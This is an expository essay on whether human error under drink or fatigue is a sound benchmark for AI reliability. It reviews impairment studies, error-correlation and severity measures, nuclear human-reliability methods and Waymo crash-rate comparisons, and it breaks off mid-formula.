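# Human error under impairment as a benchmark for AI reliability

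## The argument that people make mistakes too

Human error is a common yardstick for deciding whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is reliable enough to use. The usual argument is that people make mistakes, and worse ones when they are drunk, exhausted or distracted. Society still lets people drive, diagnose patients and sentence offenders, so, the argument goes, an AI system that errs no more often than they do should be acceptable for the same work. This argument appears in debates about self-driving cars, medical software, courtroom risk scores and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

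The argument is most familiar from discussions of driving. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (2026) contrasts the 39,254 traffic deaths in the United States in 2024 with the headlines that a single robotaxi accident attracts, and concludes that "the human driver is the control group". David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, was more guarded in its release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). He said that the cars do better than people on a limited scale, and noted that human drivers may be impaired, sleepy or inattentive. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has made the same argument about language models. Business Today (2025) reported him as saying that people confidently say wrong things "a lot", and that he suspected models do so less, though "in more surprising ways".

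In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) named the general form of this argument the "Awful Human Argument". It holds that human decisions are so often bad that machines can make better ones. Solove and Matsumi reject it for decisions about people's lives because they argue that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from humans.

### Consistency, and what a tool is for

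In *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, Miessler (2025) responds to the complaint that a language model gives different answers to the same question on different days. He writes that "humans are extremely non-deterministic, and nobody seems to notice." He argues that 100 security experts would give widely varying answers about how to do a security assessment, and that a single expert who assessed an unchanged target ten times over a few months would also be inconsistent.

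Vivek Srinivasan's *Human Mirror Test*, published on viveks.info, turns the same thought into a procedure. Srinivasan replaces "AI" with "humans" in any standard applied to AI and checks whether it still looks acceptable. "AI is biased, and so we should not use AI for hiring decisions" becomes a rule against letting humans hire, which hardly anyone would accept. He adds that institutions already manage flawed people by using committees and by training and testing people before they may practise, and he would manage AI systems in similar ways.

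Axbom, who writes on digital ethics, called the argument "bizarre" in a September 2025 post. Comparing AI to a pocket calculator, he wrote, "I use a calculator when I want the right answer, ALL THE TIME." He does not want one that is sometimes wildly wrong and gives no sign of how confident it is. Axbom (2024) had earlier objected on grounds of responsibility, arguing that people build, deploy and use the machine, so its errors are extensions of theirs, and it makes little sense to allow it mistakes of its own as if it were another colleague.

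Miessler and Axbom mostly have different tasks in mind. No instrument gets a security assessment right every time, so the client has to choose among fallible assessors. A calculator does get arithmetic right every time, so a chatbot that adds badly is worse than a tool people already have. Axbom's point about confidence also holds up fairly well when people are judged by the same standard, since an accountant who was occasionally wildly wrong but always sounded equally sure would lose clients. Applying one standard to people and AI systems can therefore count against an AI system as well as in its favor.

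The argument is also logically incomplete. Robin K. Hill's *Observation of Bias* sets out one version: AI systems show bias; people show bias; therefore we should use AI systems. The conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that AI systems reach fewer biased conclusions than people do, or that developers can eventually free them of bias, and Hill regards neither as established. Hill concedes that the same two premises also fail to support the opposite conclusion, that we should use people. Hill's own preference for people rests on an extra premise, that people sometimes recognise their own bias and AI systems do not. Either conclusion therefore depends on the added premise, and which premise a speaker needs depends on what he or she is trying to decide.

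Philosophers have debated a narrower form of the consistency claim, which concerns transparency, or how well anyone can see why a decision was made. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worried that people hold automated decisions to an "unrealistically high standard", possibly because they overrate how well human decision-makers can explain themselves. Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, disputes the inference that if AI is at least as transparent as we are, nobody should ask it to be more so. He argues that human opacity is stable, similar from person to person, and reasonably safe, whereas AI systems differ from one another and change fast, so the same amount of opacity may hide more danger. If new kinds of human appeared who were just as varied, fast-changing and possibly indifferent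 to human concerns, he says, we should not entrust decisions to them either. He concludes that the stricter demand on AI is not a double standard, because it would apply to anyone with those properties.

This reasoning seems right, but how much extra transparency it justifies depends on how dangerous the opacity is. Hill's leading example, an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, will persuade only readers who already share that fear. His worry that algorithms will find new and better-hidden ways to discriminate is easier to accept. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

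Miessler has a point about psychology. An essay on om.co (2026) describes research on the "perfection scheme", the implicit expectation that machines, unlike people, will perform without fault. In a 2022 study in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, people reacted more strongly and judged more punitively when an AI breached that expectation. These reactions do not settle whether a stricter standard is justified.

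### Impairment, bias, reliability and benchmark

Impairment is a temporary state, such as intoxication or lost sleep, in which a person performs below their normal level. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a norm of good reasoning, and sober, rested people have it too. One example is the availability heuristic, described by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Skeptic uses it to explain why one robotaxi crash frightens people more than thousands of ordinary car crashes.

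Everyday talk of "human error" covers both impairment and bias, but they call for different baselines. Impairment is a shortfall from what the same person does on a good day. It goes away once the alcohol has worn off or the doctor has slept, so a researcher can measure it by testing the same people in both states. A bias is a shortfall from an outside norm, such as the rules of probability, and is present even on the person's good days. An AI system compared with a rested, sober judge is therefore still being compared with a biased one. The remedies differ for the same reason. An employer can send a drunk worker home, but a bias calls for a change in procedure, such as Srinivasan's committees. Solove and Matsumi list the failings that the Awful Human Argument relies on: limited experience, slowness, emotion, impulsiveness and cognitive biases. Nearly all of these are present even in people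 who are well rested.

Reliability is how consistently a person or system does a task correctly under stated conditions. Without those conditions, a claim of reliability means very little. In *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, Lin and Zhang (2025) quote engineering standards that also require a specified period of time. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that an average test score measures a system's capability but doesn't establish its reliability.

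In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure an AI agent's consistency separately from its accuracy. They run the agent, a program that carries out tasks with software tools, several times on each task and record the share of successes, *p*. Consistency of outcome is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the other half has a consistency of 1, because every *p* is 1 or 0. An agent that solves each task on half its attempts has a consistency of 0. Both are 50% accurate, but only the first agent's failures are predictable enough for a user to learn which tasks not to give it. Across the 15 models the researchers tested, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

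In machine learning, "benchmark" means a fixed set of test tasks, but in arguments about human error it means the level of human performance a system is measured against. That level can be set in several ways. The average-human benchmark is the error rate of everyone who does the task, including impaired people. The unimpaired benchmark is the performance of a sober, rested and attentive person, and it is harder to beat where impairment causes many of the errors.

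### Four questions

People use the comparison with human error to answer at least four questions, and they often slide from one to another without notice.

Deciding whether to replace particular people calls for a replacement comparison, which uses the error rate of those whose work the AI system would actually take over. In *The Best Available Human Standard*, an essay on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick asks whether the best AI available at that moment and place would do better than the best human who is actually able to help. An experienced co-founder beats a chatbot, but most people with a business idea have no such co-founder. Mollick writes, "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody." The same test can go against the AI system, since a hospital with a good specialist on duty gains nothing from software that beats the average doctor.

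Setting a minimum standard for driverless cars does not require knowing how many drunk drivers are on the road. On 23 January 2026, a robotaxi run by Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, struck a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The car had braked, and the injuries were minor. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) points out that the car did well by the standard of typical human reactions, but may have failed by the standard of a professional driver, who would have slowed down before any child appeared because of the double-parked cars and the crossing guard. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) takes a similar position on work such as a nurse's diagnosis of sepsis, arguing that an AI system should meet at least the standard that applies to a human in the same situation.

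Human error also serves as a counterexample in arguments about whether a system has an ability at all. Miessler mocks critics who call AI stupid because it cannot count the b's in "blueberry"; by that reasoning, he says, Einstein was stupid because he could barely dress himself. If people who plainly have an ability sometimes fail to show it, a single failure cannot prove that a model lacks it. The distinction between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (what someone shows of it on a given occasion) makes the same point. The counterexample does not prove that the model has the ability, and it does not depend on whether people fail more or less often than the model.

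Safeguards against human mistakes fit known patterns of human error. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, note that casinos rotate their dealers because people slip when they do one task for too long, and that hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. An AI system that makes mistakes as often as people do, but in a different pattern, could get past all of these safeguards.

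A statistic can be relevant to one of these questions but of little use for the others. NetChoice's *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn't Human*, an industry group's case for driverless cars, cites 12,429 deaths in American alcohol-impaired-driving crashes in 2023, close to a third of all road deaths that year. The number is relevant to replacement, at least where robotaxis take over trips that drunk people would have driven. It has little bearing on the minimum standard, since learners have to do more than drive better than a drunk person to pass a driving test. It does not help with the question of ability, because a drunk driver who crashes knew how to drive. It justifies checks such as roadside breath tests, but these would not detect any problems in a car run by software.

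### Error rate, severity and correlation

Two parties can have the same error rate, which is the share of cases they get wrong, and still differ in error severity, which is how much harm a mistake does. Their error correlation, the degree to which they go wrong on the same cases, can also be high or low.

Two hypothetical judges each allow or dismiss the same 100 appeals, most about parking fines and a few about prison sentences. Each judge gets 10 wrong, an error rate of 10%. All of Judge A's mistakes concern parking fines, as do nine of Judge B's, but Judge B's other mistake leaves an innocent person in prison.

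Averaging hides most of this difference. Rabanser and colleagues weight a minor harm at 0.25 and a grave one at 1, and multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity. With those weights, Judge A scores 0.025 per case and Judge B 0.0325, a small gap that obscures the harm to the prisoner. They exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

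Now leave severity aside and look at which appeals the judges get wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, start from the agreement that chance alone would produce. Two judges who are each right with probability 0.9, independently of each other, will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they should agree 82% of the time. Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level, divided by the most there could be:

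κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judges make mistakes on entirely different appeals, they agree on 80 of the 100 and κ is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. If they make mistakes on the same ten, they agree on all 100 and κ is 1.

Suppose the court has both judges decide all 100 appeals and sends each disagreement to a third judge. If the first two make their mistakes on different appeals, they disagree 20 times, and those 20 cases contain every error that either of them made. If they make their mistakes on the same appeals, they never disagree, and ten wrong decisions go through. Each judge's error rate is 10% in both scenarios. So an AI system that only matches a human expert may be a very good second reader if it makes its mistakes on different cases, even though matching the expert may be a poor reason to dismiss them.

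Language models tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, yet a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that it gives as typical among human forecasters. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models share more of their errors, so a second model may become less useful as a check on the first as both improve.

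## How drink and lost sleep change human performance

Alcohol suits experiments on impairment because a breath test shows how much is in the body. The usual measure is blood alcohol concentration (BAC), written as a percentage, so 0.05% means 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Scotland and the Australian states set the limit for drivers at that level, and the rest of the United Kingdom sets it at 0.08%. Tiredness has no such unit, which makes it hard to say how tired is too tired to drive. In the late 1990s, sleep researchers began to use the BAC scale for this purpose.

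### Fatigue in units of alcohol

*Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997), published in *Nature*, is the best-known comparison. Dawson and Reid tested people's hand-eye coordination after many hours awake and after doses of alcohol. Being awake for about 17 hours impaired performance as much as a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.05%, and 24 hours as much as 0.10%. They concluded that moderate fatigue impairs people more than the legal limit of alcohol does.

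Many places prohibit driving with a BAC above 0.05%. If a tired person performs as badly as someone at that level on a test of skills that matter for driving, the tired person should also be considered unfit to drive. But one coordination test is weak support for that conclusion.

Williamson, Feyer and colleagues (2000), in *Development of Measures of Fatigue*, therefore repeated the comparison with eight tests. Their 39 volunteers included 20 long-haul truck drivers. After half a day of practice, each volunteer stayed awake for 28 hours in one condition and drank four measured doses of alcohol over a morning in the other, up to a BAC of about 0.10%. Some started with alcohol and some with sleep loss. For each person, the researchers estimated the test score at a BAC of exactly 0.05%, then looked for the hour at which that person first did as badly when short of sleep. Depending on the test,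 this took an average of 16.9 to 18.6 hours awake. The volunteers had got up a little before six, so they reached this point between about 10:30 p.m. and just after midnight, when many people are still driving.

The raw scores are more informative than the equivalence. The table gives some of the averages that Williamson and colleagues report.

| Measure | No alcohol | BAC 0.05% | BAC 0.10% | 2 hours awake | 18 hours awake | 22 hours awake |
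|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed signals, simple reaction test | 0.36 | 1.17 | 2.81 | 0.69 | 1.67 | 3.10 |
| Reaction time, same test (ms) | 489 | 534 | 566 | 494 | 521 | 540 |
| Reaction time, vigilance test (ms) | 958 | 1,094 | 1,361 | 1,020 | 1,225 | 1,511 |
| Symbols decoded correctly | 99.0% | 97.8% | 94.5% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| Correct answers, logical reasoning | 23.2 | 21.9 | 20.1 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 22.5 |

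On the vigilance test, a monotonous watch for rare events, 22 hours awake slowed people even more than a BAC of 0.10% did. On the logical reasoning test, volunteers gave about three fewer correct answers at the higher dose of alcohol, but after 22 hours awake they did slightly better than they had in the morning. Alcohol, but not lost sleep, also made people less accurate on a visual search test. Saying only that 18 hours awake "equals" a BAC of 0.05% would therefore wrongly suggest that a tired person reasons like a drunk one.

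Williamson and colleagues did not expect their volunteers to reason so well. They note that a 1996 meta-analysis by Pilcher and Huffcutt had counted difficult cognitive tasks among those most vulnerable to sleep loss. One explanation they offer is that the harder tests were interesting enough to keep people alert. If so, the deficit depends partly on how boring a task is, and a person watching an empty motorway at midnight may be more impaired than one solving puzzles at the same hour.

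### How solid the equivalence is

The figure of 17 to 19 hours awake is an average that includes only volunteers whose performance fell to the level seen at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%. Their share ranged from 41% for accuracy in decoding symbols to 86% for spatial memory, so on some measures most people never showed the deficit in the hours analysed.

This selection also produces an odd result for spatial memory. Sleep loss matched the 0.10% deficit after an average of 17.9 hours awake, slightly earlier than the 18.1 hours for 0.05%, even though the 0.10% deficit is larger. The most likely reason is that the two averages came from partly different groups of people.

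The body clock makes people sleepiest in the early hours of the morning, which is when the longest periods awake in this experiment fell. Williamson and colleagues found signs of this daily rhythm in several measures of speed but in few measures of accuracy. People who have been awake for 18 hours may therefore perform differently at midnight than at noon.

In *Qualitative similarities in cognitive impairment associated with 24 h of sustained wakefulness*, Falleti, Maruff and colleagues (2003) pointed out that people improve at a test when they repeat it, which can mask a decline. They controlled for practice with repeated baseline sessions and expressed the changes as effect sizes, which put different tests on a common scale. In *Fatigue-related impairment in the speed, accuracy and variability of psychomotor performance*, Maruff, Falleti and colleagues (2005) accepted the idea of expressing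 fatigue in terms of alcohol but called the statistics in three earlier comparisons flawed. The general finding that a long day awake can hurt performance about as much as a few drinks looks sound, but the exact hour at which the two match is much less certain.

### A comparison at the wheel

Driving is very different from pressing buttons. Lowrie and Brownlow (2020), in *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving*, tested 30 young adults in a driving simulator three times, several weeks apart: rested, after 24 hours awake, and after enough white wine to put them just over the Scottish drink-drive limit. After the wine, their average breath reading corresponded to a BAC of about 0.06%.

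Both conditions made people steer worse. Their average deviation from the ideal path in a lane-changing task was 0.33 when rested, 0.54 after the wine and 0.62 without sleep. The two conditions differed much more in their effect on reactions. Braking time rose from 1.67 seconds to 1.76 with alcohol and to 2.13 after a night without sleep. Lane-change reactions slowed from 2.79 seconds to 2.93 with alcohol and to 3.58 without sleep.

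On this evidence, one sleepless night impairs driving clearly more than a BAC just over 0.05%, though the size of the difference depends on whether one measures steering or reactions. The evidence is limited because Lowrie and Brownlow did not randomise the order of the conditions, the volunteers were about 21, and a simulator is duller than a real road, which probably exaggerates the effect of tiredness.

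### Slow responses and missing ones

The averages also hide a difference in how lost sleep and alcohol make people fail. Roehrs and Roth (1995), in *Alcohol-Induced Sleepiness and Memory Function*, describe sleep-deprived volunteers who did not respond to signals during microsleeps, which are episodes of sleep lasting less than 15 seconds. Between these lapses, a tired person can respond fairly normally. One of Lowrie and Brownlow's sleepless drivers fell asleep at the wheel and veered off the simulated road. In another experiment that Roehrs and Roth review, volunteers who had drunk 0.75 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight responded more slowly on two attention tasks but responded every time.

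Average reaction time can hide rare but long lapses. Suppose one driver brakes after 0.5 seconds on 99 occasions out of 100, but has a microsleep on the remaining occasion and takes 5 seconds. A second driver takes 0.545 seconds every time. Their averages are identical, so a study that reported only the average would show them as equally impaired, even though only the first driver is ever unresponsive for several seconds.

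Alcohol can make people miss signals as well as respond slowly, so its effects are not cleanly separate from those of sleep loss. In the experiment by Williamson and colleagues, missed signals on the simple reaction test more than tripled at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05%. The effect may depend on the dose and on how dull the task is.

Alcohol and lost sleep can impair the same abilities, but their relative effects differ by ability. *Ethanol and sleep loss* tested four doses of each and found that both had linear effects on how quickly people fell asleep when given the chance. An hour of lost sleep had 2.7 times the effect of a gram of alcohol per kilogram of body weight. On reaction time in a vigilance test, the two had equal effects. *Effects of a moderate evening alcohol dose. II* found that an evening drink made people less steady within the lane in simulated driving but had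 no effect on any measure of vigilance, while both driving and vigilance got worse the longer people stayed awake.

Tests designed to catch drunkenness may therefore miss tiredness. In *Sleep Deprivation Does Not Mimic Alcohol Intoxication on Field Sobriety Testing*, Citek, Elmont and colleagues (2011) had police officers give the standard roadside exercises to 29 adults, once after a full night's rest and once after at least 24 hours awake, with measured drinks on both occasions. Lack of sleep did not mimic the effects of alcohol. This weakens the claim American defendants sometimes make that they failed because they were tired, but it also means that an exhausted driver could pass.

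### Short nights, and drink on top of them

Most tired people have slept too little for several nights rather than stayed up all night, and the effects add up. *Fatigue in Aviation* (Wingelaar-Jagt et al., 2021) cites a study in which pilots' sleep fell from 7.8 hours a night to under 6 over a week of duty, a total loss of 15 hours. Performance declines progressively under such restriction, and faster when the nights are shorter. The review lists sustained attention, long-term memory and executive functioning (planning and control of one's own thinking) as the abilities most noticeably affected. The effect on executive functioning seems to conflict with the good reasoning scores in the Williamson experiment, although a single reasoning test covers only a small part of executive functioning.

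Roehrs and Roth describe a similar build-up in the laboratory. Volunteers who spent only five hours in bed for several nights in a row fell asleep faster in daytime tests as the days went on. Counting hours since waking would not capture this, because someone who has had five short nights may have got up only two hours ago.

Alcohol also affects people more when they have slept less. In one experiment, people who had spent five hours a night in bed for five nights became as sleepy after 0.4 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight as people who had spent eight hours a night in bed did after 0.8 grams. In another, volunteers showed clear impairment from 0.75 grams per kilogram after an ordinary eight-hour night but no impairment from the same dose after a week of ten-hour nights, even though their breath alcohol readings were the same.

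Blood alcohol concentration (BAC) does not fully describe a drunk person's condition. Two drivers with the same BAC can be in very different states if one has slept well all week and the other hasn't. A driver can also still be sedated after BAC falls to zero, since Roehrs and Roth report that alcohol's sedative effect lasts for at least two hours after the alcohol has gone.

### Who suffers, and who notices

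People vary widely in how well they cope with lost sleep. Among Lowrie and Brownlow's drivers, the standard deviation of lane-change reaction times, a measure of spread around the average, was 0.46 seconds when they were rested, 0.57 seconds after drinking and 1.37 seconds without sleep. Some sleep-deprived drivers were barely worse than usual, while others were falling asleep. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* also reports large differences among younger adults kept awake for 26 hours. The average result for sleep-deprived drivers may therefore describe few of them.

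People are poor judges of their own impairment, especially after small amounts of alcohol. The Physiological Society's *Blood alcohol levels much lower than the legal limit impair hand-eye coordination* describes an experiment in which some measures of coordination fell by more than 20% at a BAC of only 0.015%. The study's first author, Terence Tyson, told Medical Xpress (2020) that "most people feel they are unimpaired after one drink".

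With larger doses, people do notice some impairment. Lowrie and Brownlow asked volunteers to rate their fitness to drive from 1 to 5. The average was 4.7 when rested, 2.8 after alcohol and 2.5 without sleep, and people who felt worse tended to drive worse. But they rated the two conditions as nearly equal, although their reactions were delayed by an average of 0.63 seconds without sleep and only 0.12 seconds after alcohol. After a cup of coffee, the sleepless volunteers raised their rating to 3.4, but their steering got worse. (One cup may have been too little, or the second round of tests may have tired them more.) Roehrs and Roth add that people who sleep too little for a long time forget what full alertness feels like, so they underestimate how sleepy they are.

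### From the laboratory to the road

Slower reactions matter for safety only if they lead to crashes. Williamson and colleagues say that nobody had yet established how the deficits on their tests relate to crash risk. They argue by analogy that, because crash risk is known to rise with blood alcohol above 0.05%, an equal deficit from lost sleep may well have a similar effect.

For alcohol itself, the link comes from case-control studies. Researchers measure the BAC of drivers who have crashed (the cases) and of drivers on comparable trips who have not (the controls). They then compare the odds of having drunk in each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the crashed drivers and 2% of the others are over some level. The odds ratio is

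(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 5.4

and, because crashes are rare, this is close to the relative risk, the number of times more likely a driver over that level is to crash. The control group is indispensable here. NetChoice's figure that alcohol-impaired-driving crashes account for almost a third of American road deaths cannot yield a relative risk without some estimate of how many drivers had been drinking and got home safely.

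Blomberg and colleagues carried out a study of this kind for American road-safety officials in 2005. Lowrie and Brownlow cite it as finding that crash risk climbs rapidly with BAC and that the increase is statistically significant from 0.05% upwards. This does not mean that 0.04% is safe, because a small increase in risk needs a very large sample to reach significance, and the coordination experiment found sizeable deficits at less than a third of that level.

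Case-control figures have other limits. People who choose to drive after drinking may be younger or more reckless than those who do not, and some of them would crash more often even when sober. Researchers can adjust for age and time of day, but hardly for recklessness. A relative risk also does not show the absolute risk. If a sober driver crashed once in every 50,000 trips, a driver with five times the risk would crash once in every 10,000 and still arrive safely on nearly every trip. A system that is "better than a drunk driver" might therefore almost always succeed, or might fail quite often, depending on how drunk the driver is.

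There is less evidence on fatigue outside the laboratory, partly because no test measures it as a breathalyser measures alcohol. A US National Transportation Safety Board study, cited by Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues, compared airline crews who had been awake for nearly 14 hours with crews who had been awake for about five. The crews who had been awake longer made 40% more errors, mostly by failing to do something they should have done. Laboratory scores matched those at a blood alcohol level of 0.05% only after 17 to 19 hours awake, and most scores in the Williamson experiment had hardly changed by 14 hours. Fatigue may therefore affect real work sooner than it affects short tests. However, the study did not randomly assign crews to early or late flights, so something else about the late flights may explain part of the difference.

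### Impairment as a multiplier

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability of human error. *Human Error Quantification Using Performance Shaping Factors in the SPAR-H Method* (Blackman, Gertman and Boring, 2008) describes one widely used technique. SPAR-H starts from a nominal error probability, the chance of an error under ordinary conditions. An online summary, *SPAR-H*, gives this as 1 in 100 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do about it) and 1 in 1,000 for action (carrying out a known procedure).

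The analyst then rates the situation on eight "performance shaping factors". These include available time, stress, training and fitness for duty, the factor under which fatigue and intoxication fall. Each rating has a multiplier:

error probability = nominal probability × m₁ × m₂ × … × m₈

A multiplier of 1 leaves the probability unchanged. According to Boring and Blackman, the levels typically run from nominal to degraded to severely degraded, and some factors also have levels for better-than-usual performance.

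If an analyst assigns an operator at the end of a long night shift a multiplier of 5 for degraded fitness and 1 for everything else, the chance of a wrong diagnosis rises from 0.01 to 0.05, and the chance of a wrong action from 0.001 to 0.005. If responding to an alarm takes one diagnosis and one action, and the two errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (0.95 × 0.995), or about 5.5%, compared with about 1.1% for a rested operator. Multiplying can produce a probability above 1 when several conditions are poor at once. For example, three multipliers of 5 would turn 0.01 into 1.25. Analysts have to correct the product in such cases.

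SPAR-H is convenient, but its multipliers are poorly supported. They derive from an older technique called THERP, whose own data are of unclear origin. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce high-quality data and continued reliance on expert judgement among the persistent limitations of the whole field.

The scores from Williamson and colleagues suggest that a single multiplier for fitness would not work for every task. Between 2 and 22 hours awake, missed signals on the reaction test rose by a factor of 4.5 and errors in decoding symbols by a factor of 1.3, while errors in logical reasoning did not rise. At a BAC of 0.10%, missed signals rose by a factor of 7.8 and decoding errors by a factor of 5.5. A multiplier of 5 would therefore be about right for a tired person's missed signals but far too high for their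 reasoning errors.

Even these factors are uncertain, because rested people make so few errors. The volunteers missed an average of 0.36 signals before drinking and 0.69 on the morning of the sleepless day, although they were sober and rested both times. If the lower figure were the baseline, 22 hours awake would multiply missed signals by 8.6 instead of 4.5. Results from a computer test also may not apply to work in a control room.

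A newer method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), IDHEAS-ECA, is less crude in this respect. The NRC says the analyst breaks a task down into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. The method could therefore represent an operator who is likely to miss an alarm but would respond sensibly after noticing it. It still needs good data on each function, and those data are scarce.

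### What a benchmark has to specify

A claim that an AI system outperforms "an impaired human" means little unless it specifies the degree of impairment and the measure used. Suppose a system misses two signals on average in the simple reaction test. It does better than the Williamson volunteers did at a BAC of 0.10%, when they missed 2.81, but worse than they did at 0.05%, when they missed 1.17. It also does worse than the volunteers did after 18 hours awake, but better than they did after 22. On reaction time, the system would probably do better in every comparison, because software can respond in far less than half a second.

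A usable benchmark has to specify the dose of alcohol or sleep loss, the task and the performance measure. For alcohol, the dose is the blood alcohol concentration, preferably reported with how the person has slept. For fatigue, it includes the hours awake, the sleep on previous nights and the time of day. Where a rare lapse can kill someone, the measure should include the worst responses as well as the average.

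The average-human benchmark avoids choosing a dose by including people in whatever state they are in. But the standard then depends on how many people in the group being averaged are drunk or short of sleep, and that share differs between a Tuesday morning and a Saturday night. This is one reason the crash rates of robotaxis are hard to interpret.

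## Robotaxi crash rates compared with all human drivers

The most recent independent comparison of robotaxis with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that came out in July 2026. It compares Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers in the same places, and covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police.

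The benchmark is an average across all human drivers, including those who were drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Some of Waymo's advantage therefore comes from human drivers' drinking and fatigue. That share is probably small for ordinary crashes, where distraction seems to account for much more. Alcohol matters most in fatal crashes.

### What the 68% counts

Comparing robotaxi crash records directly with those of human drivers would make almost any robotaxi look dangerous, because robotaxi companies and private motorists report crashes under very different rules. Federal rules require the companies to report even minor crashes, and until 2025 these included a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, and about a third of those that injure someone.

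Teoh and colleagues therefore filtered the company reports, removing duplicates, incidents off public roads, incidents in which the software was not driving, and events that were not really crashes. Then they read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted a crash that set off an airbag, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Of the 736 crashes across all companies, 22% met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of them, or about 1.3 per million miles, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million.

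The result depends on those judgements. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint on automated driving systems (ADS), Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar test to the federal reports, and 26.8% of the crashes met it instead of 21.6%. If Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68% to about 60%. Other biases make Waymo look worse. Its cars carry expensive sensors, so a light bump is more likely to do enough damage to count, and a company risks more than a motorist by not reporting a crash.

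IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies do not publish their mileage, so the 68% figure cannot be extended to robotaxis in general. Harkey, the institute's president, said the current reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Reading hundreds of crash descriptions by hand was slow and will become impractical as the fleets grow.

### City by city, and Waymo's own figures

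Waymo calculates its own comparison, but it releases the underlying data and has published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 and add a fifth city, Atlanta. Waymo claims 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with an injury, through June 2026 |
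|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| All cities | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

The two columns can differ because they count different crashes over different years. The Austin figure from IIHS rests on a small sample, since Waymo only began operating there in 2024. The difference in San Francisco is harder to explain. In Waymo's data, its cars have injury crashes about as often there as in Phoenix (0.67 per million miles against 0.56), but the human rate is more than three times as high (6.71 against 1.95). Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and denser areas tend to have more crashes. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* suggests that the low IIHS figure for the city may reflect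 inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. The San Francisco results show how much a comparison can depend on the choice of human benchmark, even before impaired drivers are separated from sober ones.

Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are generally higher late at night.

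Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have nobody inside to injure. By Jang's count, about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passenger. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang looked only at driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so the empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82% too. This answers the objection well for crashes of moderate severity, but it does not show how many people would have been injured if the empty cars had been carrying passengers.

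Robotaxis have not yet driven enough miles for a useful comparison of deaths. At the American average of 1.13 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, and chance could easily double that number or reduce it to zero. Waymo therefore does not report a separate figure for fatal crashes.

### Taking impaired drivers out of the average

Waymo says it has no crash-rate benchmark for unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles impaired people drive. One can still estimate how much impaired drivers affect the overall human crash rate.

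Suppose that impaired people drive a share *s* of all miles, and that they crash *r* times as often per mile as sober drivers. The average crash rate is then

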